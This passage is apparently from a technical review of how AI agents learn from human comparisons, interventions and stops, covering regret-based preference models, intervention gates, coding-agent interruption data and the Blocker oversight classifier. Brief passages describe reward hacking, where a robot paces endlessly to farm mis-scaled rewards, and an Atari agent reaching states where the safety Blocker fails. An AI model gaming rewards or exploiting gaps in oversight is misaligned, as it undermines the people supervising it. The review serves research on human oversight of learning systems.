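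Both clips start at a value of −10. Walking towards the door leaves the robot seven steps away, so the regret is −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0. Walking away leaves it thirteen steps away, so the regret is −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6. Putting the negative regret into the Bradley–Terry formula, with β = 1, gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁶) = 0.998 that the person prefers the first clip.

The two models can also make opposite predictions. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other clip, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the summed reward, but the crash into the wall hasn't happened yet, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer the clip of the car about to hit the wall.

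Regret is the negative of the optimal advantage, summed over the clip. COACH, the algorithm that learns from live praise, also treats feedback as an advantage, but measures it against the agent's current behaviour. Regret is measured against the best possible behaviour, so it doesn't change as the agent improves. The person therefore has to recognise good behaviour and judge the end of a clip as though the agent will act perfectly afterwards, whatever they believe about its ability.

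When luck is involved, regret also requires people to judge the decision and ignore the outcome. For example, buying a lottery ticket still has positive regret even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how they are asked.

If people do answer by regret, their comparisons reveal more. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of all possible pairs then determine which policies are optimal, even if people never err, and that the offset causes no problem. In the shortcut example, a win and a loss have equal regret because they come from the same decision. People prefer both to the safe route if w is 11 and prefer the safe route to both if w is 9, so one error-free comparison of either outcome with the safe route is enough to tell these values apart.

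Regret takes a lot of computation because it depends on the optimal values, which change whenever the network's rewards change. Knox and colleagues approximated these values by preparing a set of policies in advance and finding which of them would do best under each candidate reward. They tested this only where the reward was a weighted sum of six known features.

An experiment tested whether summed reward or regret better predicts people's comparisons. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned to play a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each step usually lost 1 or 2. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants. The regret model predicted these comparisons best, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared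 with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for random guessing.

The regret model predicts participants' answers better than the summed-reward model, but neither predicts individual answers well. These losses mean that the regret model assigned the actual answer a geometric average probability of about 0.57, compared with 0.54 for summed reward and 0.50 for random guessing. A more direct test supports the idea behind regret. Among pairs whose summed rewards differed by the same amount, participants still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

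The regret model also needed fewer comparisons. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90, it produced near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model. With a few hundred or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model still did slightly better in almost every case. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the data solely to help the summed-reward model, which otherwise did worse than acting at random. However, the experiment used only one small map, with payoffs that the participants had just learned.

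### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Methods that assume people compare summed reward have succeeded, which needs explaining if people actually judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows what such a method learns in that case. The network is trained to give each step a number so that the sums fit people's answers. If people answer by regret, the numbers that fit are optimal advantages. In the yard, a step towards the door gets 0 and a step away gets −2, although the true reward is −1 for both.

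A robot that treats these advantages as rewards will still go to the door. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so the highest total it can collect from any state is 0, which it gets by always taking the best action. It may learn faster than from the true reward, because it can tell immediately after each step whether it chose well. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with advantages than with the true reward.

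A real network only approximates the advantages, so the offset causes problems again. If the network learns values that are all 1.5 too high, a step towards the door earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. Each trip away and back then earns 1 point, so the robot can keep collecting points by pacing up and down for ever. If the values are too low, a robot meant to patrol the yard indefinitely might end its run to stop losing points.

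In 1,080 simulated runs on 90 small grids, Knox and colleagues compared agents that treated the learned numbers as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest number. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the better agent was the one the researchers had predicted from whether the best loop had a positive or negative total and whether the task was supposed to end. Counting the steps after an ending as zero moved the highest number in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Taking the action with the highest number avoids the problem, since adding 1.5 to every action's number doesn't change which is highest. It also makes further reinforcement learning unnecessary, but it is only right if people answer by regret.

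The same reinterpretation applies to chatbots. Developers of systems such as ChatGPT fit the summed-reward formula with a whole reply as a single step, then train the model to maximise the score of its current reply, ignoring later turns of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already includes the reply's consequences. Knox and Stone defended TAMER with much the same argument about praise. However, the evidence that people compare by regret comes from their judgements of vans on a grid, and raters may not think ahead that way when they judge a conversation.

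### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Researchers can try to influence people to compare options the way a preference model assumes, rather than look for a model that fits people better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught all participants the payoffs, then steered some towards summed reward and others towards regret, and left a control group alone.

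In the first experiment, participants saw each clip's summed reward or its regret but were not told to use it. This was a proof of concept, since nobody could calculate these numbers without already knowing the reward. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it, with corrections. In a variant, they learned the rule in the delivery game and then compared clips from an unfamiliar space game. The last experiment changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", the summed reward group was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

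The table gives the percentage of choices that agreed with each rule, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that rule.

| What the experimenters changed | People per group | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Taught the rule, same game | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Taught the rule, new game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
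| Changed the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

In all four control groups, people's preferences agreed with regret more often than with summed reward, which supports the earlier finding but also left less room to move them towards regret. Teaching regret had no effect in the new game, possibly because it was tiring. Participants taught regret averaged 2.4 on a seven-point scale of how hard it was to stay focused, compared with 1.2 for those taught summed reward.

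Changing the question moved people significantly only towards summed reward. In a further experiment with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers reused the question about decision-making and added a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither question moved people significantly towards its intended rule. The new question was meant to make people judge by how things turned out, but it moved them towards regret instead.

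In most of these experiments, the steered answers also produced better rewards. The exception was the group that learned summed reward and stayed in the same game. Their answers fitted the model much better than the control group's, but the rewards learned from them were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits on what summed-reward comparisons can identify about the reward function.

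The groups were small, and many participants failed the comprehension checks. In the same-game teaching experiment, the researchers excluded and replaced nine of 19 people in the control group but only one of 11 in the regret group, so the groups may have differed in more than their training. The researchers also asked the taught groups a different question from the control group (for example, which path had the highest score so far), so some of the effect may come from the wording.

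A more basic objection is that this changes the person to suit the model, when the purpose of asking was to learn from the person. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people turn what they want into answers, not what they want. That distinction is easy to maintain when the experimenters have assigned the payoffs. But nobody knows in advance what a real supervisor wants, so nobody could check whether the training had also changed the supervisor's idea of a good delivery.

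The participants' own views give the objection some support. In the same-game experiment, the experimenters asked how often people agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for summed reward, so the summed-reward group probably gave many answers it didn't believe in. Teaching regret is easier to defend, but the largest gains came from teaching summed reward. Teaching regret gained only 7 percentage points in the same game and none in the new one.

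Researchers can't really avoid influencing people's comparisons, because every question and instruction shapes the answers. Christiano and colleagues asked raters to prefer a four-legged robot that was standing upright, and the resulting comparisons taught the robot better than simulated comparisons based on the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their choices when they believed they were training an AI system.

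A milder approach, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest but haven't tried, is to ask people to compare both outcomes and decisions, and to tell the algorithm which question each answer belongs to. The algorithm could learn from comparisons of outcomes that winning the lottery is better than losing, and from comparisons of decisions that buying the ticket was a mistake.

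## How models predict when a person will intervene

People compare two clips when a system asks them to, but they decide for themselves when to intervene, so a model of interventions also has to predict the timing. The part of the model that does this is called the gate, g. Researchers have proposed gates that range from random chance to a rule based on the robot's last few moves. These gates reflect different assumptions about what the person reacts to, such as the robot's current action, the action it seems likely to take next, or its recent progress.

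### Random intervention and the value gap

The simplest gate is constant, meaning the supervisor steps in with the same probability at every step, whatever the robot does. Nobody supervises like this, but it is a useful baseline because random interventions carry no information about how well the robot is doing.

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, compared it with a supervisor who reacts to bad actions. Let a_h be the action the supervisor would take and a_r the robot's action. The supervisor tolerates a gap of δ between their values:

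$$g(s) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{high}} & \text{if } Q(s, a_h) > Q(s, a_r) + \delta \\ p_{\text{low}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They set p-high close to 1, for example at 0.95, and p-low to 1 minus p-high. At the fork, the delivery robot heads for the ledge, worth 6, while the supervisor would go round, worth 8. The gap is 2, so a supervisor with δ = 1 steps in with probability 0.95 and one with δ = 3 with probability 0.05. The size of the gap makes no difference once it exceeds δ, so the model can predict the same response to a slightly clumsy turn and a fatal one. Small values of p-low also add up over many steps. At 0.05 per step, the model predicts about five needless interventions in a flawless run of 100 steps.

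The rule for when a supervisor intervenes can determine whether an algorithm appears to work. *RLIF* penalises the action just before each intervention, so what it learns depends on when the interventions happen. In one test, a simulated robot hand learned to turn a pen under a supervisor with about 40% of the reference expert's skill. It scored 81 with value-gap interventions and 34 with random ones, on a scale where the expert scores 100.

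Luo and colleagues warn that the value-gap rule may not represent real people, so they also had a person supervise a real robot arm. After about 20 minutes, the arm had learned to insert a peg every time. This is good evidence that the algorithm can learn from a person, but it doesn't show that the person followed the rule.

### A gate with a mental model of the robot

The value-gap rule assumes that the supervisor knows the robot's action in time to judge it. In MILE (Model-based Intervention Learning), Korkmaz and Bıyık replace that action in the rule with the one the supervisor expects the robot to take.

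The derivation starts with the action the person has in mind. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that they pick it by Boltzmann choice with β = 1:

$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}$$

The person also has a mental model π̂, which gives the probability of each action they think the robot might take. They step in if their own action beats the expected value of the robot's action by more than a cost c, which stands for the effort of taking over. Their judgement contains a random error that follows a normal distribution. For someone with action a in mind, the probability of intervening is

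$$\Phi\big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}[Q(s,a')] - c\big)$$

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal error is below x. It is 0.5 at x = 0, 0.84 at x = 1 and 0.16 at x = −1. Statisticians call this a probit model. The gate is the average of this probability over the actions the person might have in mind:

$$g(s) = \sum_a \pi_h(a \mid s)\, \Phi\big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}[Q(s,a')] - c\big)$$

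Suppose c = 1 at the fork and the supervisor expects the robot to take the ledge, worth 6. With probability 0.88 the supervisor has the long route, worth 8, in mind and intervenes with probability Φ(8 − 6 − 1) = 0.84. With probability 0.12 they have the ledge in mind and intervene with probability Φ(6 − 6 − 1) = 0.16. The overall probability of intervening is 0.88 × 0.84 + 0.12 × 0.16 = 0.76. It falls to 0.44 if the supervisor thinks the robot is equally likely to take either route, which has an expected value of 7, and to 0.14 if they expect it to take the long route.

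The formula doesn't include the robot's actual choice, so a supervisor who trusts the robot to go round will step in only 14% of the time, even when it is about to take the ledge.

The cost of taking over, c, matters just as much. For the supervisor who expects the ledge, raising c from 1 to 3 lowers the probability of taking over from 0.76 to 0.14, and removing the cost raises it to 0.92. But with no cost, even a supervisor who expects the robot to go round would take over with probability 0.44. Taking over usually makes no difference to them, so the choice depends on random error.

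The gate still depends on Q-values, which the robot doesn't know. Boltzmann choice provides a way around this. The denominator of π_h is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

$$\ln \pi_h(a \mid s) - \ln \pi_h(a' \mid s) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

At the fork, ln 0.88 − ln 0.12 is about 2, the same as 8 − 6. Substituting log-probabilities for Q-values gives

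$$g(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_h}\Big[\Phi\big(\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}[\ln \pi_h(a \mid s) - \ln \pi_h(a' \mid s)] - c\big)\Big]$$

The gate now contains only two policies, the person's own and the one they attribute to the robot. A neural network can represent each policy, even when the actions are continuous, such as the movements of an arm.

This step makes c meaningless as a measure of effort. Log-probabilities have very different scales in different tasks, so Korkmaz and Bıyık set both c and the spread of the random error separately for each task. They set c to 3 and the spread to 1 in a lunar-landing game, but used 70 and 100 on a real robot. We can't infer from these values whether people find it more tiring to correct the robot arm than the spacecraft.

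### Fitting the gate and learning from silence

Korkmaz and Bıyık train the two networks together. With ν = 1 for a step at which the person intervened and ν = 0 for any other step, the loss for continuous actions has two parts:

$$J_1 = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[\nu_i \ln g(s_i) + (1-\nu_i)\ln(1-g(s_i))\big]$$

$$J_2 = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,\nu_i = 1} \ln \pi_\theta(a_{h,i} \mid s_i)$$

The loss J₁ is high when the gate poorly predicts when the person will intervene, and J₂ is high when the policy network π_θ gives a low probability to the person's corrective actions. Training minimises λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂ with λ = 0.5. The J₁ term adjusts both networks, while J₂ adjusts only π_θ. The gate uses π_θ to represent the person's policy π_h. After training, the robot uses π_θ as its own policy and no longer needs the mental model.

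A step without an intervention affects only J₁. Suppose the gate predicted a 0.76 chance of an intervention at the fork, but none came. The loss for that step is −ln 0.24 = 1.43, compared with 0.15 if the gate had predicted 0.14. Training can reduce this loss by making the policy network favour the ledge, on the assumption that the supervisor doesn't mind it. It can also change the mental model to reflect a supervisor who expected the robot to go round.

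These explanations lead to opposite conclusions about what the supervisor wants. Suppose the two candidate rewards from before, one in which falls matter and one in which they don't, are equally likely. If the supervisor expected the robot to take the ledge and didn't intervene, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that falls matter from 0.5 to 0.21. If they expected it to go round and didn't intervene, the probability rises to 0.59. The robot therefore needs independent evidence of what the supervisor expected. Korkmaz and Bıyık show people three recordings of the robot's initial behaviour, and start training the mental model from the same recordings.

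In simulation, MILE matched or beat five other methods on four tasks when all the methods learned from the same number of interventions. But the simulated supervisors used MILE's own gate to decide when to intervene, so the results show that a correct gate helps an algorithm but don't test whether this gate is correct for people. On a real robot arm with a human supervisor, MILE put a block through a tight hole 80% of the time after four rounds of three runs each, while the methods it was compared with hardly improved.

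Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the gate itself by asking ten people aged 20 to 28 to supervise the same block task. In one experiment, each participant supervised five runs before the robot was retrained. In the other, each supervised five rounds of two runs, with retraining after each round. Nobody told participants how often to intervene, and they did so at a rate of 30 to 40%.

The gate predicted participants' interventions better than a rule that always predicted no intervention, which would be right 60 to 70% of the time given how often they intervened. It also beat an ordinary neural network trained on the earlier rounds. With only a few runs to learn from, MILE's built-in assumptions may have helped more than they would with more data. The participants had also just watched the robot's initial policy, so they probably knew fairly well what it would do. Korkmaz and Bıyık write that future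 work should relax the assumption that people have an accurate mental model of the robot.

The paper also acknowledges that the gate looks only at the current state, whereas people may, for example, wait for a recoverable failure before they take control. The gate also ignores who already has control. If it gave a constant intervention probability of 0.35 at every step, the average takeover would last about one and a half steps, but people usually keep hold of a joystick until they have fixed something.

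### A gate based on recent progress

Suppose the delivery robot is ten steps from the door and loses 1 point per time step. If it takes one step back and then carries on, a value-gap gate with δ = 1.5 predicts an intervention immediately, because a step back is worth 2 points less than a step forward. If the robot stands still, the gate never predicts an intervention, however long the robot stays there, because each idle step is worth only 1 point less than a step forward. A real supervisor would probably let the single step back pass but intervene if the robot kept standing still.

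Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore replace the value of the current action with the change in the robot's prospects over the last k steps:

$$g = \begin{cases} p_{\text{high}} & \text{if } V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}) < \delta \\ p_{\text{low}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With k = 4 and δ = 1, three steps forward and one back improve the value by 2, so the probability of intervening stays at p-low. If the robot stands still for four steps, the value does not improve, and the probability rises to p-high.

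Teegavarapu and colleagues based their proposal on recordings of eight people, all familiar with remote control of robots, who supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. The 24 runs contain about 200,000 time steps. The researchers separately trained an agent on each task and used it to estimate the optimal value functions, V* and Q*. They found that the robot's current action was about as good, relative to the best available action, when people stepped in as when they didn't. But the robot had made less progress over the preceding steps when people stepped in, and this held for every participant and every task.

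Progress predicted interventions better than the current action did. The progress gate predicted 60.6% of the interventions that happened (its recall), but only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted happened (its precision). A gate based on how bad the current action was had a recall of 44.9% and a precision of 11.4%. Random guessing at the rate at which people intervened scored 8.4% on both.

Even this modest advantage calls for caution, because Teegavarapu and colleagues trained participants to intervene when they judged the robot unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. People who follow that protocol will produce data that a progress gate fits. A study that told participants only to help the robot succeed would be a fairer test of what supervisors do of their own accord.

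Teegavarapu and colleagues also do not say whether they used different recordings for tuning and testing. They searched over k from 1 to 32 and δ from −0.5 to 0.5 for the best prediction score on "held-out" human data, then reported precision and recall on data they also called "held-out". If the recordings were the same, the scores are somewhat too high. The effect might be small, since they chose one pair of values for all participants and tasks, but it could still favour the progress gate over a competitor that was not tuned this way.

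The search selected k = 9 and δ = −0.158, a threshold that mostly detects setbacks rather than stalls. Teegavarapu and colleagues treat V* as roughly 0.99 raised to the number of steps left to the goal. A robot 22 steps away then has a value of about 0.80, and losing 0.158 would put it about 44 steps away, which is more like dropping the object than getting stuck. A robot that does nothing for nine steps loses no value, so the tuned gate leaves the probability of intervention at p-low. However, the plotted examples show takeovers after plateaus as well as drops.

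The published probabilities are also hard to reconcile with the scores. They are 0.599 for p-high and 0.377 for p-low, so a supervisor simulated with them would intervene at least 37.7% of the time when the gate applies. The tested rule flagged only about 29% of moments. This estimate uses the precision of a random guess, 8.4%, which equals the true rate of interventions in the test data. Multiplying that rate by the progress gate's recall and dividing by its precision gives the share of moments flagged (0.084 × 0.606 / 0.175). The scores therefore seem to describe the threshold alone, without the simulated supervisor's added randomness.

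Teegavarapu and colleagues also tested whether their simulated supervisor ranks learning algorithms in the same order as people do. Four people supervised six algorithms on two tasks, and the simulation reproduced the human ranking exactly (a rank correlation of 1.0). The random and value-gap gates reproduced it less accurately. Six algorithms can be ordered in 720 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

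However, each algorithm's place in the human ranking is based on eight runs. Two of the six algorithms learned almost nothing within the budget, so their order could easily have been reversed. The ranking also tests more than the gate, since a simulated supervisor needs rules for what to do and how long to do it. Teegavarapu and colleagues took the length of each takeover from the human recordings and the corrective actions from a partly trained agent that succeeded 50 to 70% of the time.

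The study used an imperfect agent because the participants' corrections were poor by the reference agent's standard. On average, a corrective action left the robot with 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the best action, compared with 1.91 for actions in human demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from success than before. This comparison may be partly unfair to the participants, because they took over in awkward positions, where any correction is difficult. A person who grasps an object from the left also scores badly if the reference agent has learned to grasp it from the right.

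None of these comparisons included MILE's gate, so they don't show that progress predicts interventions better than expectations do. The two ideas may describe the same behaviour. Someone who has watched the delivery robot make little progress near the ledge may stop trusting it to go round, which in the earlier example raises the probability of intervening from 0.14 to 0.76. Korkmaz and Bıyık suggest a similar idea for future work, which is to model a supervisor who updates their beliefs about the robot while watching it.

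### Four styles of supervision on the web

A web agent can wait for approval before each click, so its supervisor can see the next action as well as the previous ones. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CowCorpus, a data set of 400 such sessions. Twenty people used a browser extension in which GPT-4o proposed and highlighted each action, and they could let the agent proceed, pause it or take over.

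Each person did ten standard tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and ten of their own choice. They could try each task up to three times and decided which attempt to submit, so the data may leave out some of the worst sessions.

Participants gave three main reasons for stepping in: the agent had made a mistake or got stuck in a loop, its actions didn't match what they wanted, or the website was too hard for it to use, for example because of a captcha. Some people discovered a preference only when they saw the agent about to violate it. For example, they asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, then objected to the one it picked. A value gap explains this kind of intervention only if the model allows for values that the person never mentioned.

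Guo and colleagues measured how often each person stepped in, how many steps they took compared with the agent, how late in the task they acted, and whether they gave control back. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the 20 people into four groups:

- Takeover users step in rarely and late, and usually finish the task themselves.
- Hands-on users step in often, also fairly late, and alternate with the agent.
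- Hands-off users let the agent work alone.
- Collaborative users step in earlier and for short periods, and consistently hand control back.

The differences are plausible, and they show that one gate may not suit everybody. The evidence for exactly four styles is weaker, because Guo and colleagues set the number of groups to four and the algorithm would have divided almost any 20 people that way. With an average of five people in each group, a few more participants could change the boundaries.

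The size of the data set is uncertain too. Guo and colleagues report 1,476 human steps in total, but their averages of 1.6 per standard task and 0.9 per chosen task give a total of only about 500. People therefore took either about a third or about a sixth of the steps themselves.

In the prediction test, a language model received the session so far, the current page and the agent's proposed action, and predicted whether the user would intervene. Guo and colleagues excluded the hands-off group because it contained no interventions. That left 1,247 steps for training and 251 for testing, and users intervened at 37 of the test steps. The reported results include accuracy, precision, recall and a timing score, which gives credit for predicting the exact step and subtracts a penalty for each early false alarm. The penalty grows with the square of the false alarm's distance from the actual intervention.

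| Predictor | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts an intervention | 0.853 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always predicts one | 0.147 | 0.147 | 1 | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 0.741 | 0.182 | 0.216 | 0.147 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.681 | 0.179 | 0.324 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.681 | 0.213 | 0.432 | 0.262 |
| Gemma 27B before training | 0.239 | 0.154 | 0.919 | 0.187 |
| Gemma 27B after training | 0.853 | 0.500 | 0.216 | 0.303 |

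Guo and colleagues report that training on CowCorpus improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points from a very low start. Before training, Gemma predicted an intervention at almost every step. Afterwards, it was exactly as accurate as a rule that never predicts one. It predicted an intervention at 16 of the 251 steps, was right about eight of them, and missed the other 29 interventions.

Still, the trained model is more useful than the constant rule, because half of the interventions it predicted were correct, although only one step in seven was an intervention. Its advantage over the untrained commercial models, all from 2024 or 2025, is smaller than the accuracy suggests. Its timing score of 0.303 barely exceeds Claude's 0.293. When given two examples and told to reason, Gemini predicted 57% of interventions with a precision of 0.22, a slightly better balance of precision and recall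 than Gemma's.

Under the published formula, a model that never predicts an intervention would get a timing score of 0.68, but its reported score is 0. The calculation must have included an additional rule for missed interventions.

Guo and colleagues also trained a separate model for each style, starting from a smaller language model. Each model usually predicted the timing of interventions best for its own group, which supports the idea that people need different gates. For the takeover group, however, the hands-on model did better. The takeover model had few examples to learn from, as that group intervened at only 11 of its 131 steps.

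In the live test, the agent asked for help only when the model predicted that the user was likely to step in. Four of the original 20 participants returned, along with 12 new ones. Their ratings on six questions, about topics such as control, effort and speed, averaged 36.8% higher than the earlier ratings of the original agent.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from comparing two rounds with mostly different people. Those who returned may have been the ones who liked the agent. Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between returning and new participants, but with only four people in one group, their test could detect only large differences. People also no longer had to watch every step in the new version, which they might have appreciated even if its requests had come at random moments. Comparing it with a version that asked equally often, but at random, would show how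 much the predictions contributed.

### How often people interrupt coding agents

Coding agents provide much larger records, from people doing their own work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code, a coding agent that works by itself after each request. The median stretch of work, or turn, lasted about 45 seconds. Users with around ten prior sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

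Newer users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic explains both trends as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. A model fitted only to interruptions would make new users look more satisfied, even though they were checking every action.

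Another possible explanation is that experienced users give the agent harder tasks, since interruptions become more common as tasks get more complex. People who didn't like the agent may also have left before they became experienced. Among Anthropic's own staff, the number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions per session and interruptions per turn are different measures, so these trends don't necessarily conflict.

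Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which is the kind of interruption a progress gate should predict. But 7% of interruptions came from people who already had enough help to continue alone, and another 7% from people who wanted to take the next step themselves. An agent that treated all interruptions as criticism would misinterpret these. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking Claude's classifications against the underlying conversations by hand.

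Rates were similar in *SWE-chat*, an independent data set, where users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of Claude Code's turns. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* describes the data set as 6,000 sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls.

Users objected after the agent finished much more often than they interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that roughly 46% of prompts were such corrections, and that interruptions and corrections together made up 50.2%. An agent that took an uninterrupted turn as approval would therefore often be wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reports that only 44% of the agent-written code in these sessions survived into the final version, but this figure alone doesn't show why the rest was dropped.

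Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In *SWE-chat*, it asked in 3.0 to 3.2% of turns, slightly less often than people interrupted it. The two studies may have sampled different users and defined clarifying questions differently.

Neither a value gap nor a progress rule alone explains when developers say they intervene. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), they reported stepping in mainly when an agent departed from the intent, scope or direction of the task. A progress rule can miss this, because an agent can make rapid progress on work nobody requested. 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them about changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous. The preference about sensitive code depends on how much damage a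 mistake could do, much like the glass jar in MILE.

The intervention rates for robots and coding agents can't be compared directly because they use different units. If a person takes over a robot once and steers it for 50 of 200 steps, the rate is 25% of steps, even though the person decided to intervene only once. If a user interrupts one of 20 coding turns, the rate is 5% of turns, whether the interrupted turn lasted ten seconds or half an hour. A gate fitted to one unit will predict far too many or too few interventions if an agent applies it to another.

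## How agents learn from stops, takeovers and silence

A gate predicts when a supervisor will step in, but an agent also needs a rule for changing its behaviour afterwards. If the supervisor steers the delivery robot off the path to the ledge, the robot could copy the steering, avoid whatever it did just before the takeover, or record everything and use a task reward to work out which steps helped. Unlike copying, avoidance doesn't require the supervisor to steer well, only to know when to intervene.

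### Copying the correction

Imitation treats a correction as a demonstration of the right action. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains a policy to reproduce recordings of an expert. These recordings rarely show how to recover from a mistake, so a small error can take the learner into unfamiliar states where it makes larger ones. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, lets the learner act during training and records what the expert would do in the states the learner reaches. At each step, it executes either the expert's action or the learner's, chosen at random with weighted odds.

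Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that the coin toss spoils the recordings when the expert is a person. Drivers rely on feeling the effect of their steering. If their commands only sometimes take effect, the car seems to lag, and they may overcorrect. In HG-DAgger (short for "human-gated"), the person takes over when they judge the situation unsafe and keeps control until they hand it back. The algorithm adds only the steps under human control to its initial demonstrations. With ν = 1 for those steps and ν = 0 for the rest, a typical imitation loss is

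$$-\sum_t \nu_t \ln \pi_\theta(a_{h,t} \mid s_t)$$

MILE's loss contains the same term and another for the timing of interventions. HG-DAgger has no timing term, so its policy learns nothing from the steps at which the person did not intervene.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a simulated road with a parked car about every 30 metres. All the methods started from 10,000 steps of human driving and then collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioural cloning, measured by collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner was in control more of the time. They suspect that the apparent lag degraded the driver's corrections, but they did not measure this separately.

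HG-DAgger also uses takeovers to estimate where the finished policy is unsafe. It trains several networks on the same data and records how much they disagree at each takeover. It sets a warning threshold at the average of the last quarter of these records.

The policy can only be as good as the corrections it copies. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard rather than to avoid the situation. The supervisor may also see things the learner can't. If a supervisor swerves around a child outside the camera's view, the recording contains a swerve with no visible cause.

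### Forbidding the action

A stop provides no correction to copy, but it does identify an action that the supervisor found unacceptable. In the Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues, the overseer's decisions became training data for a classifier called the Blocker. Let B(s, a) be its estimate that the overseer would block action a. The system then applies the rule

$$(\text{action},\ \text{reward}) = \begin{cases} (a^*,\ r^*) & \text{if } B(s,a) > c \\ (a,\ r) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

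where a\* is a safe replacement and r\* is a penalty. The researchers can set the threshold c very low at first, so that the Blocker stops far too much, and raise it until the agent is able to learn the game. A needless block only slows learning, while a missed one allows a catastrophe.

In Pong, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe, even for agents it had not been trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, where the dangerous situations were more varied, the Blocker failed to block some fatal moves. At the remaining rate of 0.0001 deaths per frame, an agent would die about a thousand times in ten million frames.

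The Road Runner agent found situations in which the Blocker was wrong. As an agent learns, it reaches states that were rare or absent while the person was watching, and it can still take any dangerous action that the Blocker misses. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further sessions as the agent's behaviour changes. The rule also assumes that the overseer blocks only catastrophic actions. If they also block slow or clumsy ones, the Blocker will learn to forbid behaviour that the agent needs while it is still learning.

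### Treating silence as approval

The Blocker learns from silence in a limited way, because it counts every action that the overseer let through as acceptable. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) uses interventions to constrain the learner's value function, as Teegavarapu and colleagues describe it. If B now stands for the lowest value that the supervisor will tolerate, constraints of this kind can take the form

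$$Q(s,a) \ge B \ \text{ after silence}, \qquad Q(s,a) < B \ \text{ just before an intervention}$$

A takeover can add a third constraint, that the supervisor's action is worth at least as much as any alternative.

Suppose B is 7, and the supervisor stops the delivery robot on its way to the ledge but lets it go round. The true values, 6 for the ledge and 8 for the way round, satisfy both constraints. If the network values the way round at 5, it breaks the first constraint by 2, and training raises the estimate. If it values the way round at 7.1 or 50, the constraint already holds and training changes nothing. Silence therefore marks an action as acceptable but doesn't show how good it is. A robot that learns only from silence gets no training signal to improve on a route worth 7.1.

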